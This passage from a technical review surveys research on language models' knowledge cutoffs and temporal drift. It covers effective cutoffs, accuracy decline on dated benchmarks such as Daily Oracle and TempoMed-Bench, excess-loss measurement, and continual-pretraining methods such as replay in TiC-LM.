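ρ is the average number of changes per year before the cutoff. For a post that changes hands every four years, ρ is 0.25, and a question about a date two years after the cutoff scores 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 0.39. On facts with at least one earlier change, this formula reached an AUROC of 0.71, better than every confidence-based method. The probe reached 0.91 on the same questions, so it must use more than the rate of past changes.

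In a simulation, a system could check 20% of its answers against Wikidata. The table shows how many of the changed facts each method found.

| Method of choosing what to check | Changed facts found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Uncertainty about the first token of the answer | 45% |
| Rate of past changes | 49% |
| Linear probe | 63% |

Overall accuracy was 76.5% with the probe and 71.7% with random choice. The simulation assumes every check returns the correct answer, but EvoWiki's results suggest a real search would not always do so. The formula may also be more practical for some systems because it needs only a dated history, while the probe needs the model's hidden states, which users of most commercial models can't access.

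The probe is weaker on facts that text rarely mentions with a date. Its AUROC was 0.78 on these and 0.95 on the facts most often mentioned with one. In a larger set of 18 relations, it averaged 0.82 on kinds of fact absent from its training. Elbadry and colleagues have not yet tested models with more than nine billion weights.

The probe also covers only changes after the cutoff. If a model names a former office-holder whose successor was already in place before the cutoff, Elbadry and colleagues count the fact as unchanged, and the probe gives it a low score. In their data, five of the six models made this kind of error more often than they gave outdated answers about changes after the cutoff. A search system that relied on the probe would therefore probably leave answers like those in ViAdminShift unchecked, since the models had been trained on text about the reform but still used the old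 map.

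## How accuracy changes with the date of the question

In most tests, a model's accuracy declines gradually as the questions move to later dates, and the decline often starts years before the model's stated cutoff. If the model knew everything up to its cutoff and nothing afterwards, its accuracy would instead stay level until the cutoff and then drop sharply. The dates of the training text explain part of this difference. The tests may also contribute, because later questions can be harder or easier than earlier ones.

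### Why a cutoff is not one date

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguish a model's reported cutoff from its *effective cutoff*, the date of the version of a source that the model fits best. To find the effective cutoff for Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of its most edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, dropped the most extreme values and averaged the rest by month. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average. Every month has the same articles, so the differences between months come from edits.

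Three models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text that includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, clearly fitted Wikipedia versions from that month best. RedPajama's training data include a copy from March 2023, but the model best fitted versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched those data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions from before 2023.

"Dated Data" identifies two reasons a model's effective cutoff can be earlier than its stated one. First, new web crawls contain many old pages, so a crawl from 2023 includes copies of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. Second, the software developers use to remove duplicates from training data misses near-copies that differ only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. Old versions can therefore appear many times and the newest only once. The Pile avoids this by including its Wikipedia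 copy three times. A model trained on the Pile without these duplicates had no sharp minimum in perplexity across article dates, and its effective cutoff was earlier.

A model's knowledge can also extend past its stated cutoff date, by up to a few months according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), which recommends using the release date as a strict upper limit. PELCRA warns that even this limit is less reliable for models available only through a developer's online service. *FinCutBench* (2026) estimated cutoffs from models' financial knowledge. Its estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 matched Anthropic's "reliable" date rather than the end of the training data, and its estimates for OpenAI's models were later than the official dates.

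The same model can be more up to date on some facts than on others. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested two OLMo 2 models, with a cutoff around 2023, on 18 facts that change regularly. Some of the models' answers were current at the cutoff, while others had been correct only in earlier years.

### Questions from each day's news

Daily Oracle is a test made from daily news, so it can show how accuracy changes from month to month. To build it, Dai, Teehan and Ren (*Are LLMs Prescient?*, 2024) select six articles a day from five American news outlets, three at random and three about the biggest stories. GPT-4 writes two true/false questions and two multiple-choice questions about each article. A second model scores every question from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, such as whether the answer was unknowable before the article appeared, and the researchers keep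 questions that score at least 13 out of 14. One question is about which streaming service would carry the film *The First Omen* by May 2024 (the answer was Hulu). Answering it requires a forecast if the model's cutoff is earlier than the article; otherwise, the question is about the past.

Dai and colleagues tested eight models on 31,510 questions from January 2020 to December 2024. Average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true/false questions, where guessing gives 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple choice, where guessing gives 25%. Two models increasingly refused to answer, which counted as an error, but the decline remained without the refusals.

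The table shows the average yearly change in accuracy before and after the cutoff, in per cent, for the five models with a known cutoff.

| Model and cutoff | True/false: before → after | Multiple choice: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, September 2021 | −4.3 → −3.4 | +0.1 → −0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, March 2023 | −2.0 → −6.5 | −2.2 → −1.3 |
| GPT-4, April 2023 | −5.8 → −2.0 | −4.2 → −18.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, April 2024 | −4.8 → −12.4 | −6.3 → −11.8 |
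| Gemma-2-2B, July 2024 | −1.4 → −3.7 | −4.5 → −4.1 |

Accuracy fell faster after the cutoff in six of the ten comparisons. GPT-4's decline depended on the form of the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the year of its cutoff, its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 66.8% to 56.4%, while its true/false accuracy stayed at about 60%. The yearly changes are rough. In six of the ten comparisons, the overall average that Dai and colleagues report lies outside the range between the "before" and "after" figures, so the three figures can't all cover the same months.

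Accuracy still fell over the five years when Dai and colleagues used search to give Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3-8B up to five relevant news articles from before the date of each question. More recent articles raised Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy. Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with articles than without them if they were all published before its own cutoff.

The models then received the article that each question came from. Accuracy rose to around 90% for the better models, but most models still did worse on later questions. Dai and colleagues attribute this decline to outdated internal representations and conclude that models need continual pretraining. Lazaridou and colleagues had found no such decline when a model read the article containing the answer, though the models they compared had training text only a year apart.

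Another explanation is that the later questions were harder, and three details in the study make this plausible:

- All eight models declined faster from around September 2021, although their cutoffs differ by years. Dai and colleagues suggest that training collections contain more text from before that date, but a change in the news or the questions would also affect all models at once.
- From October 2024, newer models wrote and filtered the questions, so the last months of the test are not fully comparable with the earlier ones.
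- Questions that people had submitted to forecasting websites showed no clear trend. Dai and colleagues blame poor question quality and a shortage of questions from the early years.

Dai and colleagues show that the mix of topics in Daily Oracle stayed fairly stable, but questions on the same topic can differ in difficulty. For example, GPT-4 might write more convincing wrong options for one year's news than for another's.

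### A steady decline on medical guidelines

Medical guidelines change less often than the news, and each revision has a date. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, used them to build TempoMed-Bench. They linked guidelines to earlier versions from the same organisation and had a language model find recommendations that had changed. This produced 721 multiple-choice questions. The options for each question are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other plausible treatments and "I don't know".

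GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 55% and 25%. When Guan and colleagues grouped the questions by the year of the current guideline, accuracy declined roughly in a straight line from older to newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at any model's cutoff. They suggest that training text contains less about newer guidelines because fewer people have cited them so far.

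This explanation fits the slow decline before the cutoff, but the test is too small to rule out a drop at the cutoff. The current guidelines date from 2008 to 2026, so the test averages 38 questions a year. With so few, chance alone can move a year's accuracy by about 15 points in either direction. A recommendation may also appear in clinical trials before it enters a guideline, so a model could learn it before the guideline's official date.

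An older guideline can be harder for models to recall than the newer version that replaced it. When Guan and colleagues named the year of the earlier version in the question, the models' accuracy was 25–54% of their accuracy on the current version. One set of search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines by 5.6 points, while another lowered it by 3.2.

### Removing the difficulty of the test year

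Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, separated the effect of a model's age from the effect of the test's difficulty. They divided three large collections of web text, which begin in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025, by year. They then trained a separate model with 411 million weights on each year's text, using the same design and 8.2 billion tokens each time.

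Write L(s,t) for the loss of the model from year s on test text from year t. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity. The *excess loss* is

ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

L(t,t) is the loss of a model whose training text comes from the test year. If the text of year t is hard for any model to predict, both terms rise, and the difference stays about the same. These invented losses show why the correction matters:

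| Training text | Loss on 2015 text | Loss on 2020 text |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| 2020 | 3.04 | 2.88 |

On 2020 text, the 2015 model has a loss of 2.95, while a model trained on text from that year gets 2.88. The 2015 model therefore has an excess loss of 0.07, so its perplexity is about 7% higher. Its raw loss doesn't reveal this decline, because the 2020 text is easier and the loss falls from 3.00 to 2.95. Lazaridou and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with their stale and control copies, but Thomas and colleagues made it for every pair of years.

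In all three collections, excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the gap widened. A model trained on older text also did worse on newer text than a model trained on newer text did on older text. Users face the worse case, because a released model always has to deal with text written after its training.

Excess loss controls for the difficulty of the test year but not for the quality of the training text. In the invented example, the excess loss is 0.07 from 2015 to 2020 and 0.04 in the other direction. The difference could arise because predicting the future is harder than predicting the past, or because text from 2020 is better training material. The numbers would be the same if the gap in time added 0.055 to the loss in both directions and training on the better 2020 text lowered it by 0.015. Adding the two directions cancels out any such advantage, so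 there is stronger evidence that excess loss grows with the gap than that it depends on the direction.

Thomas and colleagues report that automatic quality scores for two of the collections hardly changed over the years, which makes a difference in quality less likely. However, all three collections come from Common Crawl, which expanded its coverage in 2017. The number of websites then doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Later text may therefore have been more varied, and some of the drift reflects a change in which pages were available rather than in the web itself.

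*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) used a similar grid of training and test periods for smaller models that classify photographs and scientific papers or predict the ratings in product reviews. Each model learned from all the data up to a given date, as most language models do. The models that were most accurate on their own period tended to lose accuracy fastest. Models built on a frozen, pretrained network started out less accurate but declined more slowly.

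### Opposite trends in the same model

Nobody can calculate excess loss for a commercial model, because that would require a matching copy trained on each test year. Thomas and colleagues therefore looked at unadjusted scores for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna. The scores rose for later test years on StreamingQA and fell on SCIDOCA.

*StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) was the first of these, built from about 11 million news articles published between 2007 and 2020. Every question has two dates, one for the article that contains the answer and one for when the question is supposedly asked. For the test questions, the second date is always in 2020. About half of them concern articles published in the month before that date, and the rest draw on the whole period since 2007. People wrote about 8,800 of the questions and a language model wrote about 28,000. The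 researchers added a date or a phrase such as "3 months ago" to many of the machine-written questions about the past.

Liška and colleagues designed StreamingQA to compare ways of updating a model. They trained a model with 448 million parameters on articles up to the end of 2019 and then updated it each month. The updates improved its answers about recent news and caused little forgetting, but a model retrained from scratch did as well or better. For systems with search, most of the improvement came from adding the new articles to the search index, and also updating the weights helped a little more.

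Thomas and colleagues used only the 16,307 questions about the past and grouped them by the year of the article. GPT-5.6, without access to search, did better on questions from later articles. Outdated knowledge can't explain this difference, because even the newest articles are from 2020, years before the model's release.

Questions about older articles may be harder for two reasons. First, a question set in 2020 has to refer further back in time, and a phrase such as "13 years ago" requires the model to work out the year. In one of Liška and colleagues' systems, F1 was 0.36 on questions with such phrases and 0.47 on questions that gave the date. Second, the web may contain less about a minor news story from 2007 than about one from 2020.

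SCIDOCA tests whether a model can match each hidden citation in a paragraph from a scientific paper to the right source. The 70,000 examples come from papers published between 2012 and 2025. Both versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on later papers, possibly because they had less information about recent research. But the candidates in each example include every usable source that the paper cites anywhere. If later papers have longer reference lists, that alone would make the task harder.

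### Using the latest score to predict the next

A user choosing a model mainly wants to know how well it will perform on next year's questions, whatever the reason for the trend. But most benchmarks report one average over questions of all dates. Thomas and colleagues tested whether scores on recent questions predict future performance better than that average does. They ran 13 open models on 12 dated datasets, and also ran six of the models with reasoning switched on, which gave 19 results per dataset. The tasks included classifying patents, rating software vulnerabilities, matching legal citations and answering medical questions.

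The invented series below show how three simple predictions work. The historical mean gives all earlier scores equal weight. *Persistence* repeats the latest score. *Exponential smoothing* updates its prediction after each new score:

new prediction = α × latest score + (1 − α) × previous prediction

Here α is 0.5, and the first score is the first prediction. The brackets show how far each prediction is from the actual next score.

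| Earlier scores | Next score | Historical mean | Persistence | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 62, 63, 66, 68 | 69 | 63.8 (5.2) | 68 (1.0) | 66.0 (3.0) |
| 70, 66, 71, 67, 70 | 67 | 68.8 (1.8) | 70 (3.0) | 69.1 (2.1) |

In the first series, the latest score is the best guide because the scores keep rising and the old ones pull the mean too low. In the second, the mean is best because the scores go up and down without a trend and averaging evens out the noise. Smoothing is second best in both series.

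The real scores contained trends and noise. The next table shows the average prediction error in percentage points. Chronos-2 is a neural network trained to forecast all kinds of time series.

| Prediction | Error by year | Error by month |
|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Persistence | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Persistence had about a third less error than the historical mean on yearly scores and a fifth less on monthly scores. Monthly scores are noisier because they are based on fewer questions, which is probably why smoothing was clearly better than persistence by month but not by year. Scores became gradually less useful for prediction as they got older.

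A pooled average can also lead a user to choose the wrong model. One of the datasets tests whether models can categorise scientific papers correctly from their titles. A user choosing by historical mean would have picked Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 years that Thomas and colleagues tried to predict, but Qwen3-32B with reasoning was the best model in 10 of them. The older papers, on which Llama had done better, still dominated the average.

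Thomas and colleagues also separated the prediction errors that all 19 results shared from those specific to each model. Unusually hard questions in one month, for example, would add to the shared error by making every model score below its prediction. When they removed the shared error, the advantage of persistence over the historical mean fell from 35% to 26% for yearly predictions and from 20% to 3% for monthly ones. So almost all of the monthly advantage came from changes that affected every model alike, which could have been changes in question difficulty or drift that affected all the models equally.

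### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

A drop in accuracy caused by the cutoff should appear at a different date for each model, whereas a month of harder questions should affect all models in that month. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses this difference to study a problem with forecasting tests. Researchers often test forecasting ability with questions about past events, whose outcomes a model may already have read. They usually check for this by comparing the model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff.

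Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on forecasting questions that were settled after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions. Models know more about the period just before a question when that period is close to their cutoff, so accuracy declines gradually even without memorised answers.

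They therefore looked for a sudden change within a few months of each cutoff and compared it with the change in other models over the same dates. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems labeled with their release dates, GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9.0 points at its October 2023 cutoff, relative to models with later cutoffs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant drop at any other date tested.

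Zhang and Stadie compared each of four leading models with two other models on forecasting questions and found no significant drop in accuracy at any model's own cutoff, though this comparison could have missed small drops. GPT-5.5 did have a significant drop in a separate comparison with forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made before the events.

Sharp and gradual declines in accuracy can both be real. Accuracy can fall sharply on programming problems because a problem and its published solutions may enter the training text within weeks, so the cutoff separates problems the model has seen from ones it has not. It can fall more gradually on questions about news and medicine, because knowledge in these fields builds up over years and a model has some chance of predicting what comes next.

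The wording of the questions can also hide a drop. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to write questions about scientific papers published over 26 months and found no decline after the cutoff in eight leading models. A decline did appear with fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers. The decline on LiveCodeBench also disappeared when a language model rephrased the problems without changing their solutions. Machine writing doesn't always have this effect, since Daily Oracle's machine-written questions did show a decline. But steady accuracy after the cutoff is weak evidence that a model is still current, unless a differently worded test of the same facts gives the same result.

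## Updating models on years of web text

A model updated monthly for a decade would go through more than a hundred updates, compared with TemporalWiki's four, and its developers would probably train it on general web text, not only Wikipedia. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) simulates this using Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Its training text comes from 114 snapshots released between May 2013 and July 2024.

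They trained a model on the first snapshot and then updated it on each later snapshot in date order. They also avoided using later information to clean earlier text. For example, they left out a standard quality filter because its developers had trained it on pages from every year. They removed near-duplicate pages within each snapshot but kept pages that appear in several snapshots, since a few key facts on a page may change from one to the next.

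The main model has three billion weights, and a smaller one has one billion. In the longer runs, the main model trained on 440 billion tokens. The first snapshot supplied 110 billion, and each of the 113 later updates used about 2.92 billion. Shorter runs used 220 billion tokens, with the same first stage and smaller updates.

To compare updating with periodic retraining from scratch, Li and colleagues trained seven models with cutoff dates about two years apart. Each was trained on equal amounts of text from every month up to its cutoff, with as many tokens in total as one of the shorter updating runs had used by that month. Together the seven models needed 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as one of the longer updating runs.

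### Replay, learning rates and penalties

The replay method has one setting, α, the share of each update's tokens that comes from the current month. If B is the number of tokens in the update and t is the number of months so far, the current month supplies α × B tokens and each earlier month supplies (1 − α) × B / (t − 1). The table shows the split, in millions of tokens, for two values of α in the longer runs.

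| | α = 1/2 | α = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| Month 10: current month | 1,460 | 292 |
| Month 10: each of 9 earlier months | 162 | 292 |
| Month 114: current month | 1,460 | 26 |
| Month 114: each of 113 earlier months | 13 | 26 |

With α = 1/t, every month gets an equal share of the update, so new text makes up a tenth of it at month 10 but less than 1% at month 114.

The learning rate also affects how much a model forgets. Developers usually lower it along a cosine curve during training. Li and colleagues restarted this curve every month, and the best starting rate they found was a thirtieth of the original one. Higher rates made the model worse on both old and new text. In a variant called an autoregressive schedule, the starting rate also falls each month. Hou and colleagues describe a recipe that raises the rate again for each update, but it was tested on a few large updates, not on a hundred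 small ones.

Two other methods add a penalty to the training loss, as RecAdam does. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its estimated importance for earlier text, whereas RecAdam treats all weights alike. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the model's outputs.

### Ten years of updates compared with retraining

Like Thomas and colleagues, Li and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each month's text by subtracting a reference model's loss. Their reference is the last of the retrained models, which had text from all 114 months:

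R(i, j) = E(i, j) − E*(j)

E(i, j) is the log-perplexity of a model updated up to month i on text from month j, and E*(j) is the reference model's log-perplexity on the same text. The researchers tested on web pages they had kept out of the training sample. The table gives the average results of the longer runs as percentage differences in perplexity, where lower is better.

| Method | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
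|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| No replay, falling rates | +6.0% | −0.2% | +16.0% |
| EWC | +5.7% | +1.1% | +16.4% |
| Replay, α = 1/t | +0.1% | +4.5% | +17.8% |
| Replay, α = 1/2 | +0.7% | +0.7% | +16.3% |
| Replay, α = 1/2, falling rates | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
| Retraining every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

Without replay, the model was best on the current month but forgot a lot of the earlier text. EWC and falling learning rates reduced this forgetting by about a third, and LwF had no visible effect. Replay removed nearly all of it. With α = 1/2 and falling learning rates, the updated model almost matched the retrained models on earlier months and outperformed them on current and later months, with 2.6 times less computation.

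The comparison favours updating in at least two ways. By the last month, the updated model had trained on twice as many tokens as the newest retrained one. In the shorter runs, with equal token totals, the same updating method was 2.5% above the reference on earlier months and 5.7% above it on the current month, so retraining did better on both. The retrained models were also up to two years old when tested, which must explain part of their 3.8% deficit on current text. The result is therefore mainly about compute, since reusing a model's earlier training leaves more of the budget for further training.

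Model size mattered much less than replay. In the shorter runs without replay, the smaller model was 8.2% above its own reference on earlier months, and the larger model was 7.5% above its own. With replay at α = 1/2, these gaps were 2.8% and 2.4%.

### Old text helps some subjects and harms others

Li and colleagues also tested the models on accepted answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and on successive versions of the documentation for the software libraries NumPy and PyTorch. The next table shows how the share of new text affected the shorter runs. The last two columns use test material that matches each model's date as closely as possible.

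| New text in each update | Earlier web pages | Current web pages | PyTorch documentation | Mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +7.5% | +2.7% | +7.5% | +2.4% |
| 90% | +4.0% | +2.9% | +8.7% | +1.6% |
| 70% | +2.8% | +3.6% | +10.6% | +0.9% |
| 50% | +2.4% | +4.3% | +11.6% | +0.2% |
| 30% | +2.2% | +5.3% | +14.9% | −0.2% |
| 10% | +2.2% | +6.8% | +18.6% | −0.8% |

On general web pages, making replayed old text a tenth of each update nearly halved the loss on earlier pages and hardly affected performance on current ones. Raising the share above half brought almost no further benefit on earlier pages and steadily worsened performance on current ones.

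Every increase in replay worsened results on PyTorch. The library came out in 2016, so replaying earlier crawls uses training tokens that contain nothing about it. Replay also worsened results on Stack Overflow, the site for programming questions. It improved results on mathematics, which changes slowly, and on NumPy, an older library that features most prominently in the early crawls. In the longer runs, replay with α = 1/2 reduced the excess on NumPy from 7.3% to 3.9%.

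Retraining also gives uneven results. In the longer runs, updating without replay beat retraining on PyTorch by about six percentage points, but retraining beat every updating method on NumPy. On 22 standard tests of general ability, the last retrained model averaged 50.6%, and the updated models averaged between 48.8% and 50.1%. Li and colleagues recommend an α of about 0.5 because it avoids very poor results on any subject, though it is seldom the best choice for a particular subject.

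### TiC-Wiki: ten years of Wikipedia changes

TiC-Wiki, the benchmark's Wikipedia test, extends TemporalWiki from four months to a decade. Wikimedia keeps only a few months of snapshots online, so Li and colleagues took older ones from the Internet Archive, where some months are missing. The test covers 61 months between 2014 and 2024, each with 10,000 changed and 10,000 unchanged passages. Before comparing two snapshots, they removed punctuation and capitalization so that edits to these alone would not count as changes.

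The main score is perplexity on proper nouns, as in TemporalWiki's test on ordinary text. It doesn't use Wikidata, which covers only part of Wikipedia and whose snapshots don't always match Wikipedia's in date. Li and colleagues also wrote code that turns Wikidata triples into questions by finding a sentence in the subject's article that also names the object, then replacing the object with a blank, as in "Douglas Adams' most notable work is ___". But the models answered so few questions correctly that the trends were mostly noise, and the published comparison relies on perplexity.

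Forgetting was much milder on TiC-Wiki than on general web pages. In the longer runs without replay, perplexity on unchanged passages from earlier months was 2.6% above the reference, compared with 8.5% for web pages. Replay with α = 1/2 reduced the TiC-Wiki figure to 1.7%, and falling rates alone reduced it to 1.0%. Even without replay, models often did best on a given month's Wikipedia text several years after training on that month's crawl. Later crawls probably contain many of the same facts, which is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that new crawls include old copies of Wikipedia.

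The difference suggests that much of the loss on old web pages comes from something other than forgotten facts, since perplexity on a whole page also depends on its layout, style and subject. Thomas and colleagues found that documents in three collections made from Common Crawl grew longer over the years and that their mix of topics shifted. A model that adapts to newer pages will predict older ones less well, even if it retains every fact in them.

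### One update to six finished models

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied a more common situation, updating a finished model. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, they updated six open models with one to eight billion weights. Five have a cutoff of December 2023, and the sixth, Gemma 3 1B, has a cutoff of August 2024.

The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of Common Crawl pages that an automatic filter rates as educational. Öncel and colleagues used only snapshots from after each model's cutoff, up to June 2025, and mainly the 6 billion tokens with the highest ratings. They asked each model questions from Daily Oracle, the test made from daily news, and separated questions about events before the cutoff from those about events after it. Their score, macro-F1, averages the F1 for each possible answer, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most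 common one.

| Model | Change after cutoff | Change before cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Gemma 3 1B | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Average | +0.043 | +0.027 |

The models improved on recent events without getting worse on older ones, and both averages are statistically significant. These are the best results from up to nine learning rates per model, so they may slightly overstate how well the method works. However, three Qwen3 models also improved on both recent and older events without a learning-rate search. Qwen3's developers don't publish a cutoff, so Öncel and colleagues assumed one.

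It is less clear how much of the gain comes from new facts. The six models also improved by 0.028 on average on questions about events that happened after their latest training text. Newer text may help a model predict what happens next, but the update could also have made the models better at handling the questions. The results for Llama 3.2 3B are stronger evidence of new knowledge. Its score rose by 0.002 on events from 2020 to 2023, but by 0.027, 0.049 and 0.084 on events from the three half-years from January 2024 to June 2025. Better handling of the questions alone would not explain why the gain grew with each period.

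OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 3 1B gained the most. Öncel and colleagues suggest that models with less original training for their size have more room to learn, but the correlation across six models is not statistically significant, and Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit the pattern.

### Right answers gained and lost

Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, so Öncel and colleagues measured *acquisition*, the share of questions that a model got wrong before the update and right afterwards, and *forgetting*, the share that went from right to wrong. The change in accuracy is acquisition minus forgetting. For Gemma 3 1B on true/false questions from before its cutoff, acquisition was 20.7% and forgetting 13.1%, so more than a third of its answers changed between right and wrong.

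They plotted 191 such pairs from different models, learning rates and training sets, and fitted a line:

forgetting = 0.60 × acquisition + 0.025

If an update corrects 20% of the answers, the line predicts that it spoils 14.5%, for a net gain of 5.5 points. For every 10 more answers that an update corrects, the line predicts that it spoils about 6 more that were right. If an update corrects fewer than about 6% of the answers, the line predicts a net loss. In practice, 82% of the updates were net gains.

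Öncel and colleagues attribute the link to facts sharing the same weights, but guessing probably explains some of it too. Several of the models started out not far above 50% on true/false questions, and a model that gives both answers nearly equal probability may switch its answer in either direction after any small change to its weights. One way to measure this would be to update two copies of a model on the same text and count the answers that differ between them. Öncel and colleagues repeated the training of two models but report only the average scores, which changed by up to 0.015.

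The published rates also call for some caution. For OLMo 2 7B on true/false questions from before the cutoff, they imply that accuracy rose by 16.7 points, but the accuracy table shows a rise of 7 points, from 62% to 69%.

Every updated model's average score across 13 standard tests of general ability stayed within 0.01 of its original average. Scores on individual tests changed more. OLMo 2 1B gained 10 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, and lost 7 on CommonsenseQA. OLMo 2 7B lost 6 points on CommonsenseQA and 4 on arithmetic.

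### Choosing the settings for an update

Öncel and colleagues conclude that factual knowledge and general ability need different learning rates. They updated Gemma 3 1B at nine rates, and its news score was highest at a rate of 0.00003. At ten times that rate, the news score fell below the original model's, while the average on general tests rose from 0.46 to 0.52.

The evidence for the higher rate is weak, though. Three tests account for the whole rise. The largest gain was on SciQ, a set of science questions, where accuracy went from 43% to 86%. The original Llama 3.2 1B, a model of similar size, scores 92% on SciQ, so Gemma's low score may have come from a problem with the test's format that the larger update happened to fix.

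Models learned about as much with LoRA as with full training if the rank was high enough. On questions from after the cutoff, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.484 before the update, 0.540 after full training, 0.525 with LoRA at rank 128 and 0.534 with LoRA at rank 256. LoRA saved memory but not time, because each step still runs through the whole model. In TemporalWiki, the model learned less with LoRA than with ordinary updating in every month, and a higher rank might have narrowed that gap.

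More text made little difference. Öncel and colleagues tried a set of 40 billion tokens with a lower quality threshold on three models, and it helped only one. Seven passes through the 6 billion tokens did not help Gemma. Scores for the two models they followed during training levelled off within the first third of the run.

Most people use models that developers have trained further to follow instructions, so an update is of little use if that training erases it. Öncel and colleagues gave updated and original models the same finetuning on example responses and found that the new knowledge survived, though how well depended on the model and the kind of question. On true/false questions from after the cutoff, OLMo 2 7B scored 57% with the update and 52% without it. A version of Llama 3.1 8B updated at a higher learning rate gained 9 points on multiple choice, but its macro-F1 on true/false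 questions fell from 0.52 to 0.47. A second stage, which trains a model to prefer better responses over worse ones, slightly helped the updated OLMo model and slightly hurt the updated Llama model.

### Unplanned replay

The two studies seem to disagree about forgetting. In *TiC-LM*, models without replay forgot a lot, while the six models in the later study had no planned replay and mostly improved on older questions. Öncel and colleagues explain their result by noting that training on a new Common Crawl snapshot also repeats old text. Only about 30–40% of the addresses in the snapshots they used were new to the archive. The rest had been crawled before, often with much the same content.

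Other results fit this explanation. In 2021, Jang and colleagues found severe forgetting when they updated a model on newly published news articles, which would have repeated much less. TemporalWiki's Diffsets remove unchanged sentences. Li and colleagues also removed pages from a new snapshot if they had already appeared in the past few months. Even with half of each update devoted to replay, the removal raised excess perplexity on current NumPy documentation from 3.9% to 9.2%, although it helped slightly on Wikipedia.

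But recrawled pages can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues kept them in their main experiments and still found heavy forgetting. The length of time probably matters too. A crawl from 2024 has far more in common with one from 2023 than with one from 2013, so training on it does little to prevent forgetting of very old text. In *TiC-LM*, forgetting became severe only after a few years of updates, whereas the updates to the six finished models covered 16 months at most. The tests also differ, since *TiC-LM* measured perplexity on whole web pages, while the six models were tested on questions about news. On TiC-Wiki, which concentrates on names, the *TiC-LM* models forgot little even after a decade.

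Öncel and colleagues also tried three successive half-year updates on Llama 3.2 3B. Its score on events before 2024 went from 0.536 to 0.535, and its scores on later events were close to those from a single large update. Jang and colleagues had found that splitting an update increased forgetting, but they used news articles instead of recrawled pages. Three updates are too few to show what would happen after ten years.

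A direct test would update the same model with and without the recrawled pages. Öncel and colleagues argue that nobody can build a fully non-overlapping training set for most models, because developers keep the original data secret. But OLMo 2's training data are public, so the test would be possible on the two OLMo 2 models among their six.

### Which old text to repeat, and in what order

Most replay methods choose old text at random. *When to Review*, by Atreya, Batra and colleagues, instead uses a schedule from flashcard software. It grades each training example from 0 to 5 based on its perplexity, and examples with low grades return at the next step. An example that scores 4 every time returns after 1, 6, 15 and then 38 steps. *FOREVER* (2026) uses a similar idea but measures the intervals by how much the model's weights have changed instead of by training steps.

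When one-fifth of the training text was old, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct correctly answered 51.6% of questions about older Wikipedia text under this schedule, compared with 46.2% with random replay and 43.0% with no replay. The original model scored 50.2%. On TemporalWiki's facts, perplexity rose by about 30% under the schedule, far less than with ordinary updating.

Other results in the study are harder to trust. Training with random replay cut Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 77.6% to 6.8%, while training without replay cut it to 38.8%. Atreya and colleagues ran the training only once per condition, and random replay did no such damage to general ability in *TiC-LM*. The method is also sensitive to its settings. With a smaller model, raising the share of old text from 20% to 35% reduced accuracy on old facts from 49.6% to 23.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

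The order of the original training text may affect how easily a model learns later changes. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, wrote artificial biographies of people whose jobs and other details change between 2000 and 2024. They trained small models on the same records, either in date order or shuffled. The models trained in date order knew the latest facts but forgot the earlier years. They then needed 27–58% fewer training steps to learn a changed or new fact. Zhao and Zhu estimate the number of steps as

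N = D / (η × A × G)

D is the initial gap between the log-probabilities of the old and new answers, η is the learning rate, G is the size of the first gradient, and A is a constant fitted once for all the models. The models trained in date order learned faster mainly because their G was larger, so each step moved them further towards the new answer.

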